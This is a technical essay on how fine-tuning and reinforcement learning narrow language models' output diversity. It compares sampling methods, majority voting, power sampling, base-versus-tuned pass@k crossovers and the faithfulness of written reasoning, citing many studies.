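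Real training differs further from this simple case because it includes SFT, may stop before reaching the optimum, and sometimes has no KL penalty, as in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage. If training without the penalty pushes an answer's probability to practically zero, the objective can't be used to work out how common the answer used to be.

What a user can recover also depends on whether they can read the model's token probabilities. A user who sees only text can't correct a rare answer's share until that answer appears in a sample. With the probabilities, they can feed in any answer and calculate how likely it is without sampling. This works well when the possible answers can be listed, as with cities, but a model might write too many different essays to list.

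### Why temperature is a different operation

Setting the temperature to 2 is the same as the inverse just described for one-token answers, such as the cities, but generally differs from it for longer ones. Both operations take the square root of probabilities, but temperature does this one token at a time, while the inverse does it to whole answers. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) shows that the two agree on the last token of an answer, which in a one-token answer is the only token.

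Token temperature has a different effect from changing whole-answer probabilities because the probabilities are rescaled differently to add up to one. Token temperature divides by a new total at every step, and that total depends on the text so far, while changing whole-answer probabilities requires dividing only once, by a total over all possible answers. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out the algebra.

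*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives an example with two tokens, *a* and *b*, and answers two tokens long. The model starts with *a* 60% of the time. After *a*, it picks *a* again 90% of the time, and after *b*, it picks either token with equal probability. The four answers have probabilities of 54% for *aa*, 6% for *ab*, and 20% each for *ba* and *bb*. Squaring the whole-answer probabilities gives answers that start with *b* 21% of the total, while a token temperature of one half gives them 31%.

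The paper is about sharpening a distribution to improve reasoning, but we can also use its example in reverse. Suppose tuning squared the whole-answer probabilities, and we try to undo this in both ways.

| | aa | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 54% | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| After tuning | 78% | 1% | 11% | 11% |
| Square roots of whole-answer probabilities | 54% | 6% | 20% | 20% |
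| Token temperature of 2 | 59% | 7% | 17% | 17% |

Token temperature gets the second token right but underestimates how often the original model started with b, because it adjusts the first token without accounting for the two equally likely answers that follow b. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) makes the general point that matching the whole-answer version one token at a time requires information about what can follow each candidate token. Under a square root, for example, a first token that leads to 100 equally likely endings should get ten times the weight of an equally probable token with only one ending, but a sampler can't determine this from the next-token probabilities.

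The gap in the example is small, but *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) constructs another case with two-token answers in which sharpening by token and sharpening by whole answer produce almost entirely different outputs. For a long essay, the correction would depend on an enormous number of possible continuations at every step.

### Valid answers that ordinary sampling misses

Raising the temperature adds variety but also makes bad tokens more likely. Banayeeanzade and colleagues analyse this trade-off between validity and diversity. Validity is the total probability that a model assigns to valid answers, and diversity is, as before, the effective number divided by the count of valid answers. A model that always answers "Texas" when asked for a random US state has a validity of 1 and a diversity of 0.02. One that gives nonsense half the time and otherwise picks evenly among the 50 states has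 a validity of 0.5 and a diversity of 1.

They define two properties that would let a sampler have both. A model has good order calibration if every valid next token is at least as probable as every invalid one. It has good shape calibration if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid answers it leads to. For example, if "New" is a single token, a model naming a random US state should give it a probability of 8% as the first token, because four of the 50 states begin with it, and should give "Texas" 2%. Neither property is calibration in the usual sense of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

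How a model ranks tokens matters because samplers usually keep out nonsense by discarding unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to a chosen total. Min-p keeps every token with at least a chosen fraction of the top token's probability. All three cut off the ranked list, so they work well only if the model ranks valid tokens above invalid ones.

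Banayeeanzade and colleagues took partial answers to open-ended requests and had the model continue each one from different candidate next tokens, trying each token separately. The model then completed each text by always choosing the most likely next token, and an AI judge rated the result. In a story that began with "In", the top-ranked next token was "2045", which led to a good story about the last library. The token ranked 208th produced "Ineeded to write a story, so I did." The token ranked 42,273rd, "cartoons", led to a story that the judge gave full marks. Because "cartoons" ranks so far below the token that produced "Ineeded", any cutoff low enough to include the first also includes the second.

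To measure this, the researchers used precision (the share of retained tokens that are valid) and recall (the share of valid continuations that remain reachable). They let the cutoff vary freely from step to step, so the results cover any rule that cuts a ranked list, not just the three in common use. Even with the best cutoffs, higher precision meant lower recall, and the trade-off got worse from the first token to the third. Across the 14 models, larger ones did slightly better on average, but recall at a precision of 0.8 stayed low and didn't rise steadily with size.

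#### How small losses add up

Their first theorem, which concerns order, applies when a cutoff at many steps in an answer can exclude invalid tokens only by also discarding some fixed share of the valid continuations. The share of valid answers that any reliable cutoff rule can reach then shrinks exponentially with the number of such steps. If each step loses 10%, a rule can reach 12% of valid answers after 20 steps and 0.003% after 100. Loosening the cutoff helps little, because a rule that must give valid answers 90% of the time can include only two steps with a 5% chance of error.

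The theorem assumes that the sampler chooses with equal probability among the tokens it keeps. Ordinary samplers use the model's probabilities, so keeping a very unlikely invalid token does little harm. The theorem therefore overstates the harm of loose cutoffs with ordinary samplers. But these samplers will also almost never choose "cartoons", even if the cutoff allows it.

The second theorem concerns the shape of the token distribution in a model with perfect order calibration. It assumes that each token in the ranking is less likely than the one above it by a constant factor. Temperature can change this factor, but a small factor gives too much probability to the invalid tokens lower in the ranking, and a large one gives too much to the first valid token. If a high share of the model's outputs must be valid, their diversity shrinks exponentially with the number of steps at which the model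 has a real choice.

Suppose only the two top-ranked tokens are valid at every step, and each token in the ranking is a tenth as likely as the one above it. The model chooses a valid token 99% of the time, but picks the first about ten times as often as the second. After ten steps, 90% of its answers are valid. There are 1,024 possible valid answers, but their effective number is 21, so diversity is about 2%. As the required validity approaches 100%, the theorem's upper limit on diversity halves with each additional step.

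Real distributions don't follow this pattern exactly. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that probability drops steeply among the top tokens, then falls much more slowly across a long tail of unlikely ones. They describe their assumptions as a way to isolate the mechanism. Their tests with random digits support the prediction that the trade-off between validity and diversity gets worse with length. They calculated the probability of every sequence of two, three or four digits from Olmo 3 7B Instruct at different temperatures, and found that longer sequences lost more diversity at the same level of validity.

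#### What happens when the sampler gets help

If a model can give valid answers that ordinary sampling misses, a sampler restricted to valid tokens should find more of them. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested this with an oracle filter, which allows only tokens that their judging procedure marked as valid. They used it for the first two tokens of an answer and then let the model continue normally. For the standard sampling rules, they tried many settings and reported the most diverse results with a validity of at least 0.8.

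| Sampling rule | Average distance between embeddings |
|---|---|
| Oracle filter | 0.40 |
| Top-k | 0.33 |
| Min-p | 0.29 |
| Top-p | 0.25 |
| No filter | 0.25 |

Using the oracle filter for just two tokens beat every standard rule, which suggests that the discarded tokens lead to different answers and not just different openings. The evidence isn't overwhelming, since the reported spread around each average was between 0.11 and 0.15. The oracle also seems to have picked evenly among the valid tokens, so some of its advantage may come from better shape instead of better order. The judge agreed with human labels on only 81% of the texts in a check. The filter is also impractical as a sampling method because it has to complete and judge a text for every candidate token.

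A much weaker hint was enough for the task of naming a random US state. At each step, the oracle received only the number of valid tokens and kept that many of the top-ranked tokens. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, this achieved perfect validity and diversity. The model ranked the valid tokens first, so with the right cutoff, the sampler could raise the temperature without admitting invalid ones. Standard rules failed because they had to estimate the cutoff from the probabilities.

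The same hint often came close to the ideal for random digits. It fell clearly short when the digits' sum also had to meet a condition, because the model ranked some invalid digits above valid ones. Essays are probably more like this harder task, since what makes sense in the next sentence depends on everything before it.

These results show that tuned models can retain many valid answers that users hardly ever see, but not that the models gave those answers more often before tuning. When the task is to name a random state, the obvious target is an equal chance for all 50, regardless of how any earlier version of the model answered. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also leave open which stage of training is responsible.

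### Majority voting among 16 answers

Majority voting can work even with a narrow distribution, because it requires only that the correct answer be the most common one. Karouzos and colleagues tested it on the Olmo 3 models with 16 answers to each question. The table compares the accuracy of a single answer with that of the vote. CRUXEval tests whether a model can give the output of a short program.

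| Task | Base | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.0% → 80.4% | 93.0% → 93.4% | 80% → 87.6% |
| CRUXEval | 16.4% → 36.0% | 15.8% → 29.4% | 18.0% → 21.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 10.0% → 8.6% | 8.6% → 6.9% | 8.1% → 8.0% |

On GSM8K, voting adds 24 points to the base model's accuracy but only 0.4 to Think's. Karouzos and colleagues say that Think's answers are too similar to provide independent evidence. That may be part of the explanation, but Think also had far less room to improve. For every model, at least one of the 16 answers was correct on 94–97% of the problems. Always picking a correct answer when there was one would have raised Think's score by only a few points, compared with almost 40 for the base model. Even with voting, the base model was well below the accuracy of a single answer from Think.

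CRUXEval allows a fairer comparison because the three models start at similar levels. The base model gained about 20 points, Think 14 and Instruct 3. At least one of Instruct's 16 answers was correct on 76% of the questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote.

Karouzos and colleagues make a similar comparison on algebra problems. Think without its reasoning and one of the RL-Zero models both solved about 49% of the problems on the first try. RL-Zero's correct answers were about twice as varied, and voting raised its score by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think. Both comparisons fit the idea that narrowing reduces the value of repeated sampling, although the models also differ in how they were trained.

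Voting lowered every model's score on TruthfulQA. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to models settling on the misconception that a question was meant to test. Narrowing isn't necessary for such a drop, since the base model's score also fell, and by more than Instruct's. The drops are small, about 11 questions out of 817 for the base model and 14 for Think. All the models scored only 7–12% on the first try, so the vote had few correct answers to choose from.

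### Independent draws, shared errors

Independent samples don't influence one another once the model and the prompt are fixed, but they all come from the same weights, so they share whatever the model has learned wrongly. This makes voting less reliable than the word "independent" can suggest. When a model favors a wrong answer, taking more samples makes that answer more likely to win the vote. If the model has a 60% chance of giving a particular wrong answer and a 40% chance of giving the right one, a majority of 11 samples is right about 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

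You can't tell from average accuracy whether voting will help. Suppose two models each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly. One has a 70% chance of being right on every question, so a majority vote over 15 samples raises its accuracy to 95%. The other is right every time on 70% of the questions and wrong every time on the rest, so voting changes nothing. Repeated sampling with voting removes errors that vary from one sample to the next, but not errors the model makes consistently.

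Members of a committee have learned from different teachers and had different experiences, so their mistakes overlap, but usually less than those of one model answering 16 times. If a model gives 16 matching answers to a contested question, they are therefore good evidence of what the model tends to say but poor evidence that 16 informed people would agree.

Narrowing explains only some of the errors in majority votes. Tuning can raise a wrong answer's share of samples from 55% to 99%, which makes the error harder to notice because almost all the samples agree. But a majority vote with enough samples would have picked the same wrong answer before tuning.

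### Training a model to give several answers

If repeated sampling mostly returns the same answer, another option is to train the model to list alternatives. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) call this Multi-Answer RL in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (titled *Escaping the Mode* in the ICML 2026 version). The model considers several possibilities in one chain of reasoning, lists a fixed number of different answers, and gets a point for each correct one, whereas ordinary RLVR rewards a single correct answer.

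A second version of the method also trains the model to state its confidence in each answer. The reward becomes the number of correct answers minus the average Brier penalty, which is the squared gap between confidence and outcome. In one example, a patient has a fever and is coughing up blood, and the model lists tuberculosis with a confidence of 0.40 and pneumonia and bronchitis with 0.30 each. If the accepted diagnoses included tuberculosis and pneumonia but not bronchitis, the penalty would be (0.36 + 0.49 + 0.09) / 3, or 0.31, and the reward would be 1.69.

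Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers at once to each question, on three kinds of task. DDXPlus describes patients, each with a set of plausible diagnoses. Each question in the quiz dataset HotPotQA has one correct answer, but the researchers removed some of the paragraphs needed to find it. MBPP consists of short programming problems. The researchers compared each trained model's three answers with three independent samples from a model trained by ordinary RLVR. They also prompted the ordinary RLVR model for three answers at once, to separate the effect of training from that of the prompt. The results below are for the version without confidences.

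| Task and measure | Three independent samples | One request for three answers | Multi-Answer RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis: score for correct answers | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Diagnosis: share of answers that are distinct | 0.62 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Diagnosis: tokens used | 1,191 | 695 | 677 |
| Quiz: score for correct answers | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Programs: correct out of three | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.35 |
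| Programs: distinct out of three | 2.09 | 1.93 | 2.98 |

Multi-Answer RL found more correct answers on all three tasks. The number of distinct answers in a single list isn't impressive by itself, because the training rewarded the model for avoiding repeats. Asking for three diagnoses in the prompt also made nearly all of them distinct, as the work on Verbalized Sampling suggests. But the prompt alone gave less than a third of the improvement in correct diagnoses and none of the improvement in correct programs.

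In a larger comparison, Puri and colleagues drew 30 independent diagnoses from the ordinary RLVR model and ten lists of three from the model trained on lists. The lists contained about eight distinct diagnoses on average, compared with about four in the independent samples, and more correct ones. Because different lists could repeat the same diagnoses, this is better evidence that training widened the range of answers.

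Generating one list also saved computation. Three independent diagnoses took almost twice as many tokens, because each sample began its reasoning again. The samples reused many of the same phrases even when they reached different diagnoses. Ten chains of reasoning from an RLVR model may therefore vary much less than their number suggests.

The method has drawbacks, though. For diagnoses, the first answer in the list was correct 42% of the time, compared with 50% for a single answer from the ordinary model. Training for confidence worked well on diagnoses, where the average gap between the first answer's confidence and its accuracy was 0.01. But on the quiz questions the gap was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a model trained to give one answer with a confidence. Puri and colleagues found that the model's three confidences tended to add up to 1, even though the correct answer was among the three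 less than 30% of the time.

Multi-Answer RL also trains the model's confidences to estimate how likely each answer is to be correct, rather than how often the base model would have given it. A diagnosis that the base model mentioned half the time should get a confidence near zero if it is almost always wrong. Training also needs an answer key, which medical datasets and programming tests can provide. For a question like whether a city should adopt rent control, somebody would have to decide which positions to reward.

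## Whether the base model holds reasoning that tuning hides

Sampling a tuned model can't reveal the distribution it had before tuning, but if a base version is available, anyone can sample that instead. Some researchers think the base model's distribution is the one worth having. They believe that pretraining produces a very good statistical model of text, and that later training for helpfulness, safety and pleasing answers distorts it until nobody can say what the tuned model's probabilities describe.

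Suppose a historian wants ten letters to a newspaper about rent control, as readers might have written them in 1985. A chatbot's letters may reflect what people wrote then, modern clichés about the period, or whatever raters enjoyed reading. A base model given the newspaper's name, the date and the letters page heading continues the document with text that its training data make likely. The historian still can't be sure what shaped the letters, because the layout of the heading and any missing details also affect them. Supporters of this view would therefore like to train models on documents with explicit labels for date, author and kind of text, and to test them for consistency. For example, a model asked to date a letter it wrote for 1985 should usually give a year close to that.

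"Recovering" the base distribution can mean getting the right proportions, such as the share of letters that support rent control. It can also mean finding the best reasoning the base model can produce on a mathematics problem, even if it appears in only one sample out of a hundred. Most of the evidence for hidden reasoning in base models concerns the second aim.

### How power sampling works

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du start from the idea that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model's likely answers even likelier. If so, raising the base model's probability for each whole answer to a power α, and then rescaling, should have a similar effect without any training:

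target(y) ∝ base(y)^α.

They use α = 4. Nobody can calculate the rescaling total over every possible answer, so they use the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a method from 1953 that needs only the ratio between two answers' weights. It works as follows:

1. The base model writes a block of up to 192 tokens.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
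3. The program accepts the new version with probability min(1, base(new)^α / base(old)^α × q(old) / q(new)), where q is the chance that the rewriting step produces that version. Otherwise it keeps the old one.
4. After ten such attempts, the model adds another block and the process repeats. Later rewrites can start anywhere in the text, including in earlier blocks.

The q terms correct for the rewriting step proposing some versions more often than others. If the model rewrites at a temperature of 1, the formula reduces to the ratio of the new version's base probability to the old version's, cubed. A rewrite half as likely as the old version then has a one in eight chance of acceptance, and a more likely rewrite always replaces the old version. Karan and Du have the model rewrite at a temperature of 0.25, which brings the proposals closer to the target. The process uses no answer key and returns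 a single answer.

They compared it with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm described earlier, using models trained on mathematics problems. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
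| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling came within four points of GRPO in mathematics and beat it by four to six points on programming, which the GRPO training hadn't covered. It also scored higher than GRPO on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge rates answers to general requests. But lowering the temperature alone produced well over half of the Qwen models' improvement on MATH500. The large gap between the two methods for Phi-3.5-mini on HumanEval mostly reflects a poor GRPO run, which left the model worse at programming than before. Phi-3.5-mini had also been through instruction tuning, so it wasn't a base model.

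Because of the rewriting, the model generates 8.84 times as many tokens as in ordinary sampling for a typical MATH500 answer of 679 tokens. The multiplier grows in proportion to length, so with the same settings it would be about 88 for an answer ten times as long. Later methods need less computation. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the rewriting where the model is uncertain, because rewriting text that the model would almost certainly repeat wastes computation. *Power-SMC* (2026) aims at the same power distribution by building up candidate answers in parallel, and reports comparable accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed.

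### Better answers, or more varied ones

Power sampling sharpens the base distribution, so it is unsuitable for recovering variety. If the base model names Lisbon, Nairobi and Osaka with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, a power of 4 changes these to 87%, 11% and 2%. The effective number of answers falls from 2.80 to 1.58.

The method also favours stock phrases. Suppose half of a base model's answers support rent control, always in the same words, and the other half oppose it in 100 equally likely wordings. Raising each answer's probability to the fourth power would make the supporting answer a million times as likely as all the opposing ones together, so the historian's proportions would be lost.

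Karan and Du nevertheless report that power sampling keeps more variety than GRPO. They measure this by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. On MATH500, power sampling had a higher pass@k than GRPO for every k above 1, and matched the base model at the largest k. This shows that power sampling kept finding solutions to many different problems, but not that it kept the base model's range of answers to any one problem.

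*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of power sampling on three newer or smaller models, with smaller benefits. On MATH500, power sampling raised accuracy by 2.35 to 3.5 percentage points over sampling at an already fairly low temperature of 0.6. With eight attempts per problem, Qwen3-4B solved 400 of the 500 problems with power sampling and 408 without it. It solved two problems only with power sampling and ten only without it, so the accuracy gain came from solving the same problems more reliably.

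On AIME, a much harder school mathematics competition, power sampling gave no consistent gain. Qwen3-8B did worse with power sampling than when it always chose the most likely token. Among these longer answers, the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. High probability under the base model is therefore a useful guide to good reasoning on moderately hard problems but unreliable on the hardest.

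### When the base model overtakes the trained one

If training hides reasoning, a base model should solve problems that its trained version can't, given enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) report this result for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

Training can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt while lowering it over many attempts. As a made-up example, suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 1%, and training changes these rates to 60% and zero. The average success rate for a single attempt rises from 5.5% to 30%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves the first at least once and has a 92% chance of solving the second, so its average is about 96%. The trained model's average is 50%, because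 it almost certainly solves the first problem but never solves the second.

Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts each. In a separate training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's didn't close the gap. Adding a small KL penalty, which discourages departures from the base model, left single-attempt accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much worse. One would expect such a penalty to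 have the opposite effect.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model already contains all of RLVR's reasoning paths, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for the crossover. They measured perplexity, which reflects how improbable each token is on average under the base model, for answers to two AIME problems. The trained model's answers looked like ones the base model would readily write. But an average can hide a rare step. In a 1,000-token answer, one token with a base probability of 1 in 10,000 raises perplexity by less than 1%, yet it would keep the base model from producing that answer in nearly all attempts.

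They also tested a model trained to imitate DeepSeek R1, a stronger model. The trained model stayed clearly ahead of its base model at every number of attempts. Imitation can therefore add solutions that the base model rarely or never finds, though the Olmo 3 results showed that it can also greatly narrow a model's answers.

### Were the extra solutions real?

A base model given hundreds of attempts might reach some correct answers by luck. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model outperformed its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

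They also explain why rewarding only the answer should improve the reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 30% of the time, and that half of all attempts are sound. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the average reward is 0.6. Sound attempts earn more than that on average and flawed ones less, so training makes sound reasoning more common. Some flawed attempts still reach the right answer and earn the full reward, so training reinforces those too.

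Lucky guesses don't fully explain the crossover. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models could solve. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems in grade-school mathematics and five of six on AIME, compared with 23 of 25 and four of six for the trained model. The crossover also appeared in programming, where a solution has to pass many tests, which is hard to do by luck. Wen and colleagues judged reasoning with a small reasoning model trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs. That model may have been more likely to accept solutions in a familiar style.

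It is also unclear whether the curves really cross. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, points out that the estimates for neighbouring values of k reuse the same samples, so separate error bars can't establish a crossing. Yang tested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. Only one narrowly passed a proper statistical test for a crossing, and none passed after a correction for testing nine models.

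Limits on answer length also distort the comparison, because base models give rambling answers and a cut-off answer counts as wrong. At a limit of 8,000 tokens, a 1.5-billion-parameter starting model ran out of space in 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% for its trained version, DeepScaleR. The two models' curves didn't cross at that limit but did at 32,000 tokens, with statistical support.

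With the longer limit and 1,060 new competition problems, Yang found real crossovers in two models with 1.5 billion parameters, between about 10 and 60 attempts. The data did not support a loss in two models with 7 billion parameters. Yang also trained several models from the same base model. All four GRPO runs fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096, while the SFT models stayed ahead throughout. So the effect occurs in some models, but is less general than the original plots suggested.

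### Which solutions disappear, and whether new ones appear

Training affects individual problems very differently, which the average curve doesn't show. In an example from Yang, a starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Across the models studied, 2% to 3% of the problems that the starting model could solve went unsolved after training. The trained model nearly always finished its reasoning on these problems but kept giving the same wrong answer, and they accounted for the whole loss at large k.

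The feedback loop that Sinha and colleagues describe would produce this result, since an answer that rarely appears during training rarely earns a reward. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise argues that the losses fall on problems where the base model's correct answers are rare. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a theorem under which the curves must cross if training lowers success across a large enough set of very hard problems, but need not cross otherwise. Both the crossovers and the reports of models that stay ahead could therefore be correct.

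*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems during training and found that the model became able to solve some that it had earlier failed in all 256 attempts, while it lost the ability to solve a growing number of others within 256 attempts. Total pass@256 can therefore fall even when some problems become newly solvable.

The clearest case of a new ability comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They invented a programming language based on an old puzzle game, so that no model could have seen solutions in it. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of 100 test problems in 128 attempts each, which puts its average success rate below about 0.02%. Ordinary training failed because there were no successes to reward. They then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, and later switched to rewarding only complete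 solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then climbed abruptly, and the final model solved every problem. The starting model was already tuned, so the experiment provides little evidence about base models in particular. But it shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model to reliably solve problems that it would not have solved with any practical amount of sampling.

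Easier tasks give the opposite result. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a model got right only after training, and the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. A 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describes a consensus, consistent with both findings, that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more reliable when the base model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability.

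### What RLVR can imply for RLHF

None of these experiments involved human preferences. They show that reinforcement learning can make rare good answers too unlikely for repeated sampling to find, even as average performance improves. RLHF could plausibly do the same to an unusual but sensible argument. It might do so more readily, because a reward model usually scores a minority view lower than a popular one, whereas RLVR gives all correct answers the same reward.

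But the analogy fails when answers can't be checked automatically. One correct program among 256 is useful because a computer can find it by running the tests, whereas readers may disagree about which of 256 essays is excellent. Nobody has an equivalent of pass@k for RLHF that counts the reasonable views a model can still express.

### Using both models, or labelling the text

A developer who wants the base model's variety and the tuned model's quality can use both models to generate each answer. Zhang, Lu and colleagues did this to find out where the benefit of RLVR lies. At each step, they compared the most likely next token under the base model and under its RLVR version. Where the two differed, at about 4% of positions, they used the RLVR version's token, and everywhere else they sampled from the base model. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems.

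| | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts | Distinct openings in 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 61.6% | 15.6 |
| RLVR model | 19.8% | 61.4% | 3.2 |
| Combination | 19.0% | 67.5% | 9.7 |

The combination kept nearly all of the trained model's accuracy and much of the base model's variety. Its lead over the RLVR model at 256 attempts is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model is not. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole answer, in proportions that gave the same single-attempt accuracy, solved only 61.5% of problems within 256 attempts. Combining the models can therefore keep the trained model's useful choices without all of its narrowness, but it requires running both models at every step.

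The same idea exists for chat models. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) mentions base-aligned model collaboration, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2025 to trade off variety against instruction-following during generation. It also cites West and Potts (2025), who found that aligned models can be less random and less creative than their base versions.

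Springer and colleagues measured this loss of variety in stories. They had a language model label each story's location, genre, main character's name and five other features, then calculated the entropy of the labels. Among Qwen and Llama models with up to 72 billion parameters, variety increased with size in base models but mostly decreased with size in tuned ones. Asking for several stories at once narrowed the gap between base and tuned models but didn't close it.

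Their remedy resembles the labelled training that supporters of base models want. During pretraining, short tags before each passage describe its topic, setting, characters and other features, so the model learns to produce tags as varied as the pretraining text. During SFT, each example answer also has tags, but the model isn't trained to predict them. It learns to write a good answer for given tags without becoming more likely to produce the tags that are common in the SFT data. When it answers a request, it writes a set of tags and then a response that matches them.

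Springer and colleagues trained models with up to 2.5 billion parameters this way. At the largest size, story entropy was 8.56 for the ordinary base model, 6.88 after ordinary SFT and 8.30 with the tags, so the tags closed about 85% of the gap. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics was 36.4% with tags and 35.4% without. Variety fell sharply if the model skipped the tags when answering, or if only the SFT stage had used them. The full method therefore needs tags in pretraining too, so developers can't apply it to a model they have already pretrained. The experiments stopped at SFT, so later preference tuning might still narrow the choice of tags.

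### The base model as a standard

Users often can't get the base model, which is the most practical problem with treating it as the true distribution. Developers of the leading closed models offer no public base versions, so outsiders can't check what GPT-5.5 would have output before tuning. Another developer's base model can't substitute for it because the training data is different.

The training text of recent base models also includes writing by AI assistants, some already on the web and some that developers add on purpose. Zhang, Lu and colleagues noticed that Qwen3-4B-Base often began its answers by continuing the chat format, and Yue and colleagues found base-model solutions that were long and reflective, much like a reasoning model's. Neither observation proves what the pretraining data contained. But if some of it came from tuned models, part of the narrowing may already be in the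 base model, and a comparison before and after tuning would not measure that part.

Even a base model trained only on human writing wouldn't give the probabilities that one careful reasoner would. Suppose 60% of its essays support rent control. That may be because 60% of the writers in its training text were sure that rent control works and the other 40% were sure that it doesn't, so that no writer was 60% confident. The split would also change if one side published more. The spread of answers can still be informative on factual questions, since base models are well calibrated on trivia, but it is less informative where many writers share a mistake, as with the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests. Matching the base model is therefore a reasonable goal for someone studying what people write, such as the historian, but a poor way to find out what is true.

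### Written reasoning and the answer

Anyone who hopes to sample a model's "underlying reasoning" also assumes that the steps it writes are the ones that lead to its answer. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Correct reasoning can still be unfaithful, since a model could reach an answer first and then write a valid argument for it. Yue and colleagues and Wen and colleagues checked only for correctness.

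One way to test faithfulness is to change the text and see whether the answer changes. Zhang, Lu and colleagues forced Qwen3-4B-Base to begin every solution with "Alright", the RLVR model's usual opening. Accuracy on AIME rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from training. The word probably moved the model towards a style of text in which solutions tend to be more careful, since it contains no mathematics and can't have helped as a step in an argument.

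Words that look like reasoning can also mislead. The RLVR model wrote "Wait" almost six times per solution, apparently to check its work. When the researchers forced the base model to write "Wait" at set points, accuracy fell to 4.5%. Under another rule, all 282 solutions with six or more forced insertions were wrong. In 38 successful solutions by the combined model to problems the base model had failed, about three quarters of the substituted tokens were ordinary changes of wording and fewer than 3% were openings, pauses or signs of rechecking, so a reader would have trouble telling from the text which choices mattered.

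More troubling, Yang found that trained models still failed on most of the problems they had stopped solving, even when they were given up to 4,096 tokens of the base model's correct reasoning to continue from. They may have made new mistakes in the remaining steps. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that RLVR changed the output distribution without reshaping the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors.

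These results limit what we can learn from repeated sampling. If ten answers give ten different arguments against rent control, counting the arguments can't tell us whether the model reached the conclusion by ten routes or leaned towards it from the start and wrote a different justification each time. Written reasoning still helps the model to some extent, since Olmo 3 Think became much less accurate on hard problems without it.
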